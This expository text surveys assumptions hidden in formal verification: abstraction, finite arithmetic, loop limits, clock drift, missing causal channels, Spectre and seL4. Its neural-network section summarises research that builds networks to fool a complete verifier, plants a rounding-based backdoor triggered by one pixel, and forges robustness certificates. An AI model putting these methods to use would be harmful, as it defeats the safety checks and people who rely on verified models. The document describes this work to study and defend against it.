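To get back to a model with only the water level, we need an *abstraction map*, a function h that sends each detailed state to the simpler state that represents it. Here h(x, d) = x, so (8, working) and (8, jammed) both become 8. From level 8, the water goes to 6 or 7 if the drain is working and to 8 or 9 if it is jammed. The simpler state 8 doesn't include the drain's condition, so we have to decide which of these moves the simpler model should allow.

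Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, allow all of them. Their rule, now usually called *existential abstraction*, is that one abstract state may follow another if some pair of detailed states behind them does so. In symbols, if R is the detailed transition relation, the abstract model allows a move from a to b exactly when there are detailed states s and t such that

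h(s) = a, h(t) = b and R(s, t)

The same goes for starting states: an abstract state is a possible start if at least one of the detailed states behind it is. For the tank, the rule leaves the drain's condition free at every step. The original tank model did something else, which was to fix the drain as working. The two models differ as soon as the level reaches 8:

| Level now | Next level, drain fixed as working | Next level, drain left free |
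|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | the same or 1 higher | the same or 1 higher |
| 8 | 6 or 7 | 6, 7, 8 or 9 |
| 9 | 7 or 8 | 7, 8, 9 or 10 |
| 10 | 8 or 9 | 8, 9, 10 or 11 |

The proof from the first section holds if the model assumes that the drain works, and the level never exceeds 8. If the model instead leaves the drain free to work or fail, the level can rise from 8 to 9, 10 and 11, and the tank overflows. Both models have the same single state variable, but they treat the removed variable differently.

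### Why proofs about the freer model carry over

Clarke and colleagues prove that if a property holds in every behaviour of the abstract model, it also holds in every behaviour of the detailed one. For a guarantee about the water level, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Take any behaviour of the detailed model, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Apply h to each state. This gives a sequence of levels h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂) and so on.
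3. The abstract model allows every step in this sequence. The step from h(s₀) to h(s₁), for example, has a pair of detailed states behind it, s₀ and s₁, and the first really can lead to the second. The starting state is allowed for the same reason.
4. The sequence of levels is therefore a behaviour of the abstract model, so it has the property.
5. Since h doesn't change the level, the original behaviour has the property too.

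The last step works only if the map keeps the information the property depends on. A map that merged levels 10 and 11 could not be used to prove that the tank doesn't overflow.

The theorem shows why the original tank proof does not cover jams. The detailed model allows a move from (8, jammed) to a level of 9, but the original model allows no move from 8 to 9, so it omits behaviours of the detailed model and step 3 fails. Fixing a variable at one value is justified only if the variable keeps that value. Leaving it free requires no such assumption, and is the kind of over-approximation that Dalrymple and colleagues want, where feasible, in the world models of guaranteed safe AI.

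Cremers and colleagues use the same reasoning in their Wi-Fi model. They give each connection its own message queue, although a real device might have a single queue for all of them. Separate queues allow more orderings of messages, so any attack that works with a single queue also works in their model. A proof that the model has no attacks therefore covers both designs.

Because of this freedom, an abstract model can fail when the detailed one is safe. Suppose that a jammed drain always clears after one step. The level can then rise from 8 to 9, but at the next step it must fall to 8 or below, so the tank never overflows. The abstract model still allows the level to rise from 8 to 9, 10 and 11. It includes the moves from 8 to 9 and from 9 to 10 because the drain might be jammed at either level, but it does not record whether the drain was jammed at the previous step, so it cannot rule out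 one move following the other. An engineer who finds such an overflow has to check it against the detailed model, as Heitmeyer and colleagues did with their simulator. If the overflow is spurious, the engineer has to put some information about the drain back into the abstract model.

The theorem also doesn't cover claims that something is *possible*. Suppose instead that a jam is permanent. In the abstract model, the level can always fall from 8 to 6 because the drain might be working, but in the detailed model, it can never fall from 8 if the drain is jammed. The abstract model would therefore mislead someone trying to prove that operators can always lower the water. In a footnote, one of the three authors is untroubled by this limitation and prefers systems that will do something useful to systems that only might.

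Within these limits, the method can handle very large designs. Clarke and colleagues combined abstraction with model checking to verify a processor circuit design with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

But the theorem only compares the detailed model with the abstract one. It guarantees that moving from the first to the second introduces no errors, and it offers no protection against a variable missing from both. Leaving d free covers jams because someone thought of jams and added d. Neither model has a variable for water emptied into the tank from a bucket, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

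Researchers in 2005 completed their proof about the WPA2 handshake in a model that had no packet counter. Suppose they had started with a model that included the counter, repeated messages and the danger of reusing a keystream, and had then used existential abstraction to remove the counter's value. The simplified model would have allowed any packet to reuse an earlier value, so they couldn't have proved that the traffic stays private. That failure would have led them to ask what keeps the values from repeating.

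## What is lost when continuous or unbounded quantities are made finite?

After engineers choose the state variables, they must decide which values each can take. Mathematicians often find it easiest to reason about whole numbers of any size or continuous quantities, but a computer can store only finitely many values.

Binary search, a standard way of finding an entry in a sorted list, is a well-known case in which this difference caused failures. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats the process on the other half. It records the lowest and highest positions still in play and finds the middle by calculating

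mid = (low + high) / 2

and dropping any fraction. Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct, and also tested it, in the 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it had a bug. Bloch had written the binary search in Java's standard library, which had the same bug, and about nine years passed before it broke someone's program.

The formula gives the middle if low and high are ordinary whole numbers. But these programs store them in 32 bits, and the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1). Suppose a list has 1.5 billion entries, at positions 0 to 1,499,999,999, and the target is near the end.

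1. At first low = 0 and high = 1,499,999,999, so mid = 749,999,999. The target comes later, so low becomes 750,000,000.
2. Now low + high = 2,249,999,999, which is about 100 million too large to fit. Java's arithmetic wraps around by subtracting 2³², which gives −2,044,967,297.
3. Half of that is about −1 billion. No list has an entry at a negative position, so the Java program stops with an error. In C the results are unpredictable.

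One repair is to calculate low + (high − low) / 2, which never produces a number larger than high. Bloch also proposed a repair for C, but it still added two signed numbers, and the C standard doesn't define what happens when such a sum overflows. Bloch corrected the repair in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

Bentley tested the program as well as proving it correct, which is what Bloch concludes programmers must do. The bug went unnoticed because it appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were impractical in the 1980s. The assumption that the sum would always fit was therefore true in practice when Bentley wrote the proof, and it became false as computers gained memory, even though the program and the proof stayed the same.

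### Rounding the tank

The binary search model allowed unbounded integers, but the machine could represent only a finite range. The water tank model has the opposite problem, because it allows only whole-number water levels while the real level is continuous.

Suppose that the inflow is now a steady 2.4 units per step, and that everything else about the tank stays the same. The model can't store 2.4, so the engineer rounds it to 2. If the level starts at 8, the model adds 2, drains 2 and returns to 8, and it does the same at every later step. The engineer can therefore prove that the level never exceeds 8. But the real level rises by 0.4 per step:

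| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in the model | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Real level | 8 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10 | 10.4 |

The water reaches the rim at the fifth step and overflows at the sixth. A single error of 0.4 would be harmless in a tank with 2 units to spare, but this error recurs at every step in the same direction. Doubling the spare capacity would only delay the overflow until the eleventh step.

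A safer approach keeps a finite model but treats each value as a range. Cell 8, for example, stands for every level from 8 up to, but not including, 9, and the other cells follow the same pattern. The engineer then has to decide which moves between cells the model allows.

A model that follows one representative point from each cell, such as its lowest level, has the same flaw as the rounded model and never predicts an overflow. The level 8 moves to 8.4, which is still in cell 8, so in the model cell 8 leads back to itself. The next step starts from 8 again, which drops the extra 0.4.

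The alternative is to work out every cell that the water could reach from anywhere in the current cell. Levels from 8 to just under 9 move to levels from 8.4 to just under 9.4, so cell 8 can lead to cell 8 or cell 9. By the same reasoning, cell 9 can lead to cell 9 or cell 10. Cell 10 includes levels above the rim, so the attempted proof fails and the engineer learns that something may be wrong. (This is existential abstraction again, with a range of levels in place of a dropped variable.)

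Following whole cells can produce false alarms, as leaving the drain free can. Suppose the heavy inflow lasts only three steps and the level starts at exactly 8. The real level peaks at 9.2, but the model allows the water to reach cell 10 in two steps, because it doesn't record that the water started at the bottom of cell 8. Cells a tenth of a unit wide would fix this. The water would climb exactly four cells per step and, after three steps, reach the cell that starts at 9.2. If the inflow continued, the finer model would still warn of an overflow at the fifth step, one step early. The finer grid needs ten times as many cells, and a model with three such variables would need a thousand times as many states.

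### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

A similar mismatch affects the verification of neural networks. A common goal is to prove that an image classifier is *robust*, meaning that no image within some small distance ε of a given image gets a different label. Many verifiers assume that the network calculates with real numbers, but in practice networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation.

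Rounding can make even simple mathematical properties fail. The SoftSign function, which some networks use, turns x into x / (1 + |x|). With real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic. The result for 15 is 0.9375, but the result for a number about three millionths larger is roughly 0.93749994.

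Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such errors could defeat a proof of robustness. They used MIPVerify, a *complete* verifier, which means that it should always either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They took 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, all of which MIPVerify had certified as robust, and ran the networks using five different implementations of the same calculations. Their attack had three steps:

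1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just certifies it as robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the nearby image that comes closest to getting a different label.
3. Make tiny random changes to that second image until rounding errors change its label.

This worked in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. Of those 82, 32 came from one implementation, which uses a method that is faster but produces larger rounding errors. MIPVerify returned one answer for each image, although the correct answer could depend on which implementation ran the network.

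The attack needs images at the very edge of robustness, and more conservative verifiers are less exposed to it. CROWN, an *incomplete* verifier (one that may fail to reach a verdict), certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard also attacked CROWN successfully, but they had to design a special network to do it.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed networks to deceive a verifier. They describe the precision of the numbers and the order of addition as "implicit assumptions" of verification. Their attack works because 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³. If ω is a power of two larger than 2⁵³, then ω − ω + 1 gives 1, but ω + 1 − ω gives 0, because the computer rounds ω + 1 to ω.

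Zombori and colleagues built a network in which this 1 acts as a switch. The network adds the 1 last when it runs, so the switch works. MIPVerify passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, which may do the additions in another order and lose the 1. They tried three solvers with 8,500 settings of the network, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time. They also showed how to use the switch as a backdoor in an ordinary digit classifier, so that a slightly bright pixel in the top-left corner could trigger any behaviour the attacker wanted. Very small changes to the network's weights stop this attack, but Zombori and colleagues suspect others exist.

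### Can verifiers account for rounding?

A natural remedy is to store a lower and an upper bound for each number and always round the bounds outwards. Slides by the car-parts maker Continental (2026) show that this may not be enough when computers add numbers in different orders. An ordinary processor and a graphics chip may well do so. For example, a computer that adds 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right loses each 1 in turn and gets 2⁵³, while one that first adds the two 1s gets 2⁵³ + 2. If a verifier also starts with the 1s, its lower and upper bounds are both 2⁵³ + 2, which excludes the left-to-right answer. The slides describe a new verifier that takes the order of addition into account and can detect backdoors of this kind.

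Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, deals with a faster type of verifier. Let m be the margin by which the winning label's score beats a rival's, and let L be the most that this margin can change per unit of distance between images. If

m > L × ε

then no image within distance ε can put the rival ahead. Tobler and colleagues had already written a program that makes this check using exact fractions, and had formally verified it. But their guarantee still assumes that the network itself calculates with real numbers.

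Murray looked for false certificates from this program. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found them only at distances of about two millionths or less, and a search at the standard test distances of 0.141 to 0.3 found none. Murray then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to every neuron in one layer and cancelling its effect in the next. This makes almost no difference with real numbers but causes large rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. The altered digit classifier's accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the standard distance, and Murray proved at least 24 of those certificates false. For an altered network that classifies photographs, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

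So the assumption of real arithmetic did no practical harm in the ordinary networks. But as with the key-storage device, an attacker could make it matter a great deal, in this case by supplying the network.

Murray's solution is to demand a larger margin. In outline, the new check is

m > L × ε + D

where D limits how much rounding can affect the comparison anywhere within distance ε. This check rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted. It also rejects some that may be sound, but the cost is small except for the photograph classifier, and measuring the network's behaviour before deployment recovers most of the loss there. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The program used in the experiments is a separate piece of Python code that nobody has formally verified. The machine-checked theory also assumes a standard way of handling extremely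 small numbers, and some systems replace those numbers with zero instead.

Engineers could instead verify the network's actual code, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 examples, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% and the wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time.

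Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network to match the proof. Suppose that every weight and every signal in the network is a multiple of 0.1. Every product of a weight and a signal is then a multiple of 0.01, and so is every sum of such products. If the calculation error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest 0.01 removes it, and the network computes exactly what the proof assumes. Engineers can restrict a network's values in this way because they build the network, but they can't do the same to a physical quantity such as the flow of water into a tank.

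### Limits on loops and inputs

Verifiers can also make a problem finite by limiting how long a program runs or how much input it receives. *Bounded model checking* looks for errors in all runs in which each loop repeats at most a set number of times. A check that covered only five steps of the tank with an inflow of 2.4 would find no overflow.

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured how often this method catches real errors. They collected 89 known memory defects, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory, from four operating systems for small devices. One researcher put the defects back into the code. Others, who didn't know what the defects were, wrote 73 short proof set-ups for the affected functions. These exposed 66 of the defects (74%) and 19 previously unknown ones.

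The researchers found another eight defects, or 9%, only after they widened the limits. Four needed more repetitions of a loop, one needed 32 characters of text when the limit had been 20, and three needed the check to include code from other files. The loop limits had been too low because the researchers raised them only when some line of code would otherwise never run. But a loop that copies text into a space for 16 characters runs all its lines on the first pass and does no damage until the seventeenth.

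Wider limits would not have caught every defect. The checker ran out of memory on ten of the remaining fifteen, in six cases when the researchers added another file that the check needed. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to keep the limits low, even though low limits can hide defects.

Low loop limits are common. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 proof set-ups from 24 open-source projects. Engineers had set explicit loop limits in 54% of the set-ups, and the largest limit in a set-up was typically two. Only three projects used loop invariants, which are properties that every pass through a loop preserves. The proof that the original tank's level never exceeds 8 uses an invariant, so it covers any number of steps.

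A limit of two is less worrying than it sounds, because all 24 projects used *unwinding assertions*, which make the check fail if a loop could run past its limit. Of the 1,948 set-ups that ran to completion, only two failed this way. Unwinding assertions would presumably have flagged the low loop limits in the study by Amusuo and colleagues.

But an unwinding assertion covers only the inputs that the set-up allows, and 63% of the set-ups restricted them. If a set-up limits text to 20 characters, the tool can confirm that the loops run long enough for such text and still miss a defect that needs 32 characters to occur. Kolyakov and colleagues found a proof that allowed no inputs. The proof was meant to exclude two special addresses, A and B, but its author had described these as addresses that "differ from A or differ from B". Every address fits that description, so the proof excluded them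 all, and the tool reported success.

The largest recent verification effort also has a size limit, but a stated one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error.

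The proofs are about compiled code, so they should already reflect the fixed size of the processor's numbers. The 64 MB limit is easy to enforce because a program can refuse larger files. But users who ignore the limit lose the guarantee and may meet errors that no smaller file could trigger. A file under 64 MB can't contain a list of a billion entries, so a library with the faulty binary search could pass verification unless it expands its input in memory, as a decompression program does.

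## What does a model of time take for granted?

The tank model records the level once per step and leaves out whatever the water does in between. Suppose that the level is 8 at one reading. Early in the next step, a pressure surge in the supply pipe pushes in 3 units, enough to lift the level to 11. The tank holds only 10, so 1 unit spills over the rim. The surge then subsides, 2 units flow back into the pipe, and the drain removes its usual 2. The next reading is

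8 + 3 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 6

The model allows a move from 8 to 6, so the log of readings looks normal even though the tank has overflowed.

The proof assumed that at most 1 unit flows in during each step, and here 3 units flowed in. But the model uses the inflow only to calculate the next reading from the last one, so the proof needs a limit only on the net inflow. An engineer who checked that limit by comparing readings would conclude that nothing had flowed in.

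A limit on net inflow is enough to show that no reading exceeds 8. To cover the time between readings, the engineer needs a limit on all the water that enters, whether or not it flows back out. If that total is at most 1 unit per step, the level can't pass 9 between readings and the tank is safe.

Taking readings more often would catch this surge but might miss a shorter one. A limit on how fast the water can rise covers surges of any length. If the level rises by at most r units per second and the readings are T seconds apart, the level never exceeds the last reading by more than r × T. That limit r has to come from knowledge of the pipes, because it can't be worked out from the readings.

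### When are whole-number times enough?

One good reason to model time in discrete steps is that many questions about systems in continuous time are undecidable, which means that no program can answer them in every case. According to *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics* (Misra, 2018), most of these questions become decidable if events happen only at whole-number times. In *What good are digital clocks?*, Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli (1992) showed that, for a large class of systems and properties, checking only behaviours of this kind is enough to prove that a property holds in continuous time.

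In their setting, a behaviour is a sequence of states, each with the time someone observes it. Rounding a behaviour with a threshold between 0 and 1 moves each time down to a whole number if its fractional part is no larger than the threshold, and up otherwise. For example, the times 0.3, 1.4 and 2.8 become 0, 1 and 3 with a threshold of 0.5, but 0, 2 and 3 with a threshold of 0.35.

The result, as Misra states it, has two conditions:

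- If the system allows a behaviour, it also allows every rounded version of it.
- If every rounded version of a behaviour has the property, the original behaviour has it too.

The argument is then short:

1. Suppose that every whole-number behaviour of the system has the property, and take any behaviour in continuous time.
2. The system allows all its rounded versions. These use whole-number times, so they have the property.
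3. The original behaviour therefore has the property as well.

If a system's timing limits are whole numbers and include their endpoints, as "at least 2" and "at most 5" do, then rounding event times to whole numbers gives behaviour the system still allows. This can fail with strict limits, which exclude their endpoints. Suppose a valve can stick only after time 0 and before time 1. Rounding moves this event to exactly 0 or exactly 1, when the valve can't stick, so a check at whole-number times will never find a stuck valve. Engineers can replace strict limits with inclusive ones, but this produces some false alarms.

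Any property that depends only on the order of states meets the condition on properties, as do time limits such as "an alarm follows within 5 time units". Ouaknine and Worrell proved in *Revisiting Digitization, Robustness, and Decidability for Timed Automata* that a program can always decide whether a standard type of timed model meets the condition on systems. When a specification is written as such a model, no program can always decide whether it meets the condition on properties, although they note that the most common specifications do meet it.

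The result doesn't help with the surge. Rounding changes only the times of the states in a behaviour, so a behaviour in which the tank overflows still includes the overflow after rounding. But the tank model leaves out the states between readings, and a theorem about rounding can't recover them.

### Two clocks that disagree

The standard timed model is the *timed automaton*. It has a finite set of locations, which are the system's modes of operation, and a finite set of clocks that all run at the same rate. Each edge leads from one location to another and has a *guard*, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the system takes the edge. An edge may also reset some of the clocks. Taking an edge uses no time.

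In 1998 Anuj Puri showed that the assumption of equal rates can matter even if the clocks are almost perfect. De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, in *Robust Safety of Timed Automata*, illustrate this with an automaton that has two clocks, x and y. It starts in location A with x = 1 and y = 0, and it has three edges:

- from A to B if x ≤ 2, resetting x to 0
- from B to A if y ≥ 2, resetting y to 0
- from B to Error if x = 0 and y ≥ 2

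With perfect clocks, the system never reaches Error. It can stay in A for at most 1 time unit, because x starts at 1 and mustn't exceed 2. So y is at most 1 when the system arrives in B, and it can't take the edge to Error. It then has to wait at least 1 more unit for y to reach 2, so it returns to A with x at least 1 and y reset to 0. The same argument therefore applies to every later cycle.

Now suppose that x runs 1% slow, while y keeps perfect time. Let the system stay in A as long as it can and leave B as soon as it can. A full cycle lasts 2 time units, the time y takes to go from 0 to 2. The slow clock advances by only 1.98 in that time, so each time the system returns to A, x is 0.02 lower than before:

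| Cycles completed | x on entering A | y on next arriving in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

After 49 cycles the system enters A with x = 0.02. It waits 2 time units, until x and y both equal 2, then moves to B. The move resets x to 0 and opens the edge to Error. The whole process takes 100 time units. A more accurate clock only delays the failure. If x loses one part in a million, the system can reach Error after a million time units.

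Under the general drift condition with parameter ε, each clock may advance by anything from (1 − ε)t to (1 + ε)t during any t time units. Reach(ε) is the set of states the system can reach under this condition. A state is *robustly reachable* if it belongs to Reach(ε) for every ε greater than 0. In the example, Error is robustly reachable although it isn't in Reach(0), so no improvement in the clocks can make the design safe for ever.

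If the edge to Error required y ≥ 3 instead, the system could not reach Error as long as its clocks were accurate enough. De Wulf and colleagues prove that any system with no robustly reachable unsafe state can tolerate some positive amount of drift. A program can check for this, at least if every cycle resets every clock. They also show that loosening every guard by a small amount Δ, so that x ≤ 2 becomes x ≤ 2 + Δ, has the same effect in the limit as letting the clocks drift. The version of the example with y ≥ 3 is safe for any Δ below 1/3.

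Loosened guards also give a rule for real hardware, established in earlier work. It applies to a controller that repeatedly reads a clock, checks the guards and acts. Let L be the longest time one pass can take and P the longest time between clock updates. If the clock doesn't drift, the controller is safe as long as the model is safe for some Δ greater than 3L + 4P. When L and P are both 1 millisecond, the rule requires the model to tolerate errors of more than 7 milliseconds.

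### Sound and picture

*Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (Kordy, Langerak and Polderman, 2010) tests how much clock drift matters in an industrial protocol that keeps a video's sound and picture together. The device plays a sound packet every 30 milliseconds and a video frame about every 40. The picture may run up to 15 milliseconds ahead of the sound or 150 milliseconds behind it. Other researchers had verified the protocol in 1998 with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata that assumes perfect clocks. Kordy and colleagues repeated the checks, once with perfect clocks and once for robust reachability.

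The checks covered five errors in three kinds of video stream, one perfectly regular and two with small variations in timing. Each error was checked in each stream with sound and video starting together, and again with them free to start at different times, for 30 checks in all. With perfect clocks, the error was unreachable in 19 checks, and in 16 of those it stayed unreachable when the clocks could drift.

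All three lost results concern the same error, in which the picture gets too far out of step with the sound during playback. In the other three combinations of stream and start, this error was possible even with perfect clocks, so if the clocks drift, the protocol can't rule it out for any of the streams.

The protocol keeps a count of the gap between picture and sound. One clock lowers the count by 1 every millisecond. Each new video frame raises it by 40, and a different clock determines when the frames arrive. If the two clocks run at slightly different rates, the count slowly drifts from its normal value. The protocol delays a picture that gets ahead of the sound, but it can't correct one that falls behind. If the clocks differ by 50 parts in a million, a picture that starts level with the sound will be 150 milliseconds late after about 50 minutes. The other four errors depend on clocks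 that the protocol resets in time with the packets, so their drift can't build up.

Kordy and colleagues chose this protocol because they expected it to be sensitive to drift, so losing 3 results out of 19 is probably not typical. But their tool couldn't check for deadlocks, in which a system gets stuck, and a brief analysis by hand suggested that drift creates new ones. For example, a frame may arrive at the latest permitted moment, 45 milliseconds after the previous one, when a slightly fast clock already reads more than 45 and the model no longer allows the frame to be accepted. The checks for drift were also much slower, with one taking more than an hour and a half instead of 3.3 seconds.

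### How much drift can a design tolerate?

Puri's result assumes that systems run for ever and that nobody corrects their clocks. *The Surprising Robustness of (Closed) Timed Automata against Clock-Drift*, by Swaminathan, Fränzle and Katoen, examines what happens without these assumptions. It requires the guards and the description of the unsafe states to include their endpoints, like the inclusive limits above.

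If such a system takes only a limited number of steps, and the usual analysis with perfect clocks shows that it cannot reach an unsafe state, then it also stays safe under some positive amount of drift. That amount may shrink as the number of steps grows. In the example with locations A and B, if only x drifts and the system runs for 1,000 time units, it is safe as long as x loses less than 0.1%.

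Many systems regularly resynchronize their clocks, for instance by GPS. If every clock always stays less than one time unit from a shared reference, the usual analysis is again enough, however long the system runs. The lip synchronization model has a time unit of 1 millisecond, so its clocks would have to stay less than a millisecond from the reference. This also requires that the synchronization signal never fail for long. But the assumption is much easier to check than one of perfect clocks, because an engineer can measure how far the clocks stray.

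Other methods calculate how much timing error a particular design can tolerate. Bendík, Sencan and colleagues (2021), in *Timed Automata Robustness Analysis via Model Checking*, look for a minimal set of timing limits that keeps the unsafe locations unreachable, much as a validity core keeps only the conditions that a proof needs. They then calculate how far those limits can loosen before the system becomes unsafe. If the limits can't loosen at all, a small timing error is enough to break the guarantee.

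Traonouez (2012), in *A Parametric Counterexample Refinement Approach for Robust Timed Specifications*, estimates the largest timing error that a specification can tolerate. In one example, a coffee machine must serve coffee within 6 time units of the customer choosing a drink, and the customer has the same 6 time units to pay. If the customer pays at the last moment, the machine has to serve the coffee instantly, which no real machine can do. Measuring the serving time from the payment instead of the choice fixes the problem.

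A designer can also build tolerance into the controller from the start. *Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (Barbot, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses how long to wait before its next move, and an opponent lengthens or shortens the wait by up to δ. The method determines whether the controller has a strategy that always succeeds for some δ greater than 0.

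Earlier versions of this game didn't let the controller use guards that require an exact time, such as x = 2. Barbot and colleagues allow these guards, which the opponent can't disturb, for components with very reliable clocks. A modeller who writes x = 2 therefore assumes that the clock is exact, without having to state that assumption separately.

### Instant reactions and the order of events

A timed automaton takes its edges instantly. No real machine reacts instantly, but this can still be a sensible simplification. If someone pushes one end of a rigid rod, it is hard to say how much later the other end moves, and *Models of Time for a Computational World* argues that a useful model must allow a cause and its effect to be simultaneous. It describes *superdense time*, in which several events can happen one after another at the same moment, so a model can put the push before the movement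 without any time passing between them.

The simplification becomes riskier if a model combines several actions into one instantaneous transition, because in reality something may happen when only some of them are done. Suppose two control units take turns being active, and swap roles by each copying the other's current mode. If both update at the same instant, exactly one is always active. But if the active unit updates first, it copies "passive" from its partner. The partner then copies "passive" from it, and neither is active. A model in which both units update together can't produce this failure.

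Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020, *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*) faced this problem when they verified part of a control system for automated cars. The car must be able to keep driving for a while after a component fails, because the driver may not be watching the road. If a control unit, communication line or power supply fails, the software has to switch to the right fallback mode within a set time. They checked this for 42 single failures and 1,764 ordered pairs of failures, which took about 30 hours on a 40-core machine.

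Fritzsch and colleagues model the car's control units in steps of 10 milliseconds, with all the units updating together at every step. In the car itself, the units communicate over several separate networks and don't update in unison. The researchers acknowledge that their verification could therefore miss faults that depend on the order in which the units run. The verification also covers only 70 steps, or 0.7 seconds, a limit they chose by estimating how long the system needs to start up and settle after a failure.

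Fritzsch and colleagues tried to let the units run at different times, using a feature that the developers of their model checker had already marked as obsolete. It allowed a unit to stay idle for any length of time between updates, so the model checker reported many failures that couldn't happen in the car, just as the tank model gave false alarms when the drain was free to jam at every step. They wanted to let each unit fall behind by one step at most, but postponed this because it would have multiplied the running time and required an extra state variable for every unit, as well as a decision about how long a unit can really pause.

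## What happens when a cause is missing from the model or wrongly included?

Suppose that a pipe carries the tank's drained water back to the inlet, where it arrives one step later. The drain still works, the sensor is accurate, and the supply still adds at most 1 unit per step. Write r for the amount that drained during the previous step. The level now follows this rule:

- if x ≤ 7, then x′ = x + i + r
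- if x ≥ 8, then x′ = x + i + r − 2

If the tank starts at 8 with an empty pipe and the supply adds 1 unit at every step, the tank overflows at the fifth step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in the tank | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Water in the return pipe | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The drain now only moves water from the tank to the pipe, so the total rises by 1 at every step until water spills.

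The old model had the right level and the right supply. It lacked a *causal channel*, a way in which one quantity influences another. In the diagram below, each arrow leads from a cause to something it affects:

```
level ---> drained water ---> next level ---> level after that
                 |                                  ^
                 +--------- missing arrow ----------+
```

The catch-all variable u, which stood for any unexplained inflow, would include the returning water, so u equals 2 after every step in which the drain opens. But if the level stayed below 8 throughout a test, the engineer would record only zeros for u.

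### What can an observer see?

Missing channels are a particular problem for proofs of secrecy, which claim that a secret has no influence on what an outsider observes. The usual way to state this claim compares two runs of a program that have the same public inputs p but different secrets, s₁ and s₂. The program keeps its secret if, for every choice of these,

O(p, s₁) = O(p, s₂)

where O is everything the observer sees. Somebody has to decide what O includes. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a program that waits either 1 second or 100 seconds, depending on a secret, and then returns 42. If O contains only the returned value, one can prove that the program keeps its secret, although anyone with a watch can discover it.

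Programmers normally write for an *instruction set*, which describes what each instruction does to a processor's memory and registers (its small internal stores). It leaves out how long instructions take, so that chip designers are free to make them faster. One way is to add a *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading data takes a few processor cycles if it is in the cache but can take hundreds if it isn't, so the time a read takes reveals something about which data the processor used recently.

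Cryptographers knew long before Spectre that timing could leak keys. Their *constant-time* rules forbid a program from using a secret to decide which instructions to run next, to choose a memory address, or as an input to an instruction whose duration depends on that input. The rules assume a simple model in which secrets affect timing only in these three ways.

The Spectre attacks of 2018 showed that this assumption was false. Processors often guess the result of a test and carry on before they have the answer. If the guess turns out to be wrong, they undo what they did. Suppose that a program checks whether a requested position lies within a list A. If it does, the program reads the entry there and uses it to choose a position in a second list, B. An attack then works like this:

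1. The attacker requests a position beyond the end of A, where the memory holds a secret.
2. The processor guesses that the position is valid and reads the secret.
3. Before checking the guess, it reads the position in B that the secret selects. This brings that part of B into the cache.
4. It finds that the guess was wrong and undoes both reads, but leaves the cache as it is.
5. The attacker times later reads to find out which part of B is in the cache, and so learns something about the secret.

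According to the instruction set, steps 2 and 3 never happen, so the program obeys the constant-time rules. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes using this technique to read a test program's entire memory and running similar attacks from JavaScript in a web browser.

*Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era* (Cauligi and Disselkoen, 2019) extended the constant-time rules to cover speculative execution, in which a processor guesses ahead. Its model lets the attacker control the guesses, rather than describing how any particular processor makes them, so that the analysis allows for any guess.

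### What do seL4's proofs leave out?

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can access. Its developers have proved that its code meets its specification and keeps programs' data apart, in well over a million lines of proof. They also publish a list of what they take for granted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main assumptions are:

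- The low-level assembly code, about 340 lines in the ARM version, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The kernel manages the caches correctly, so that they don't change its behaviour.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
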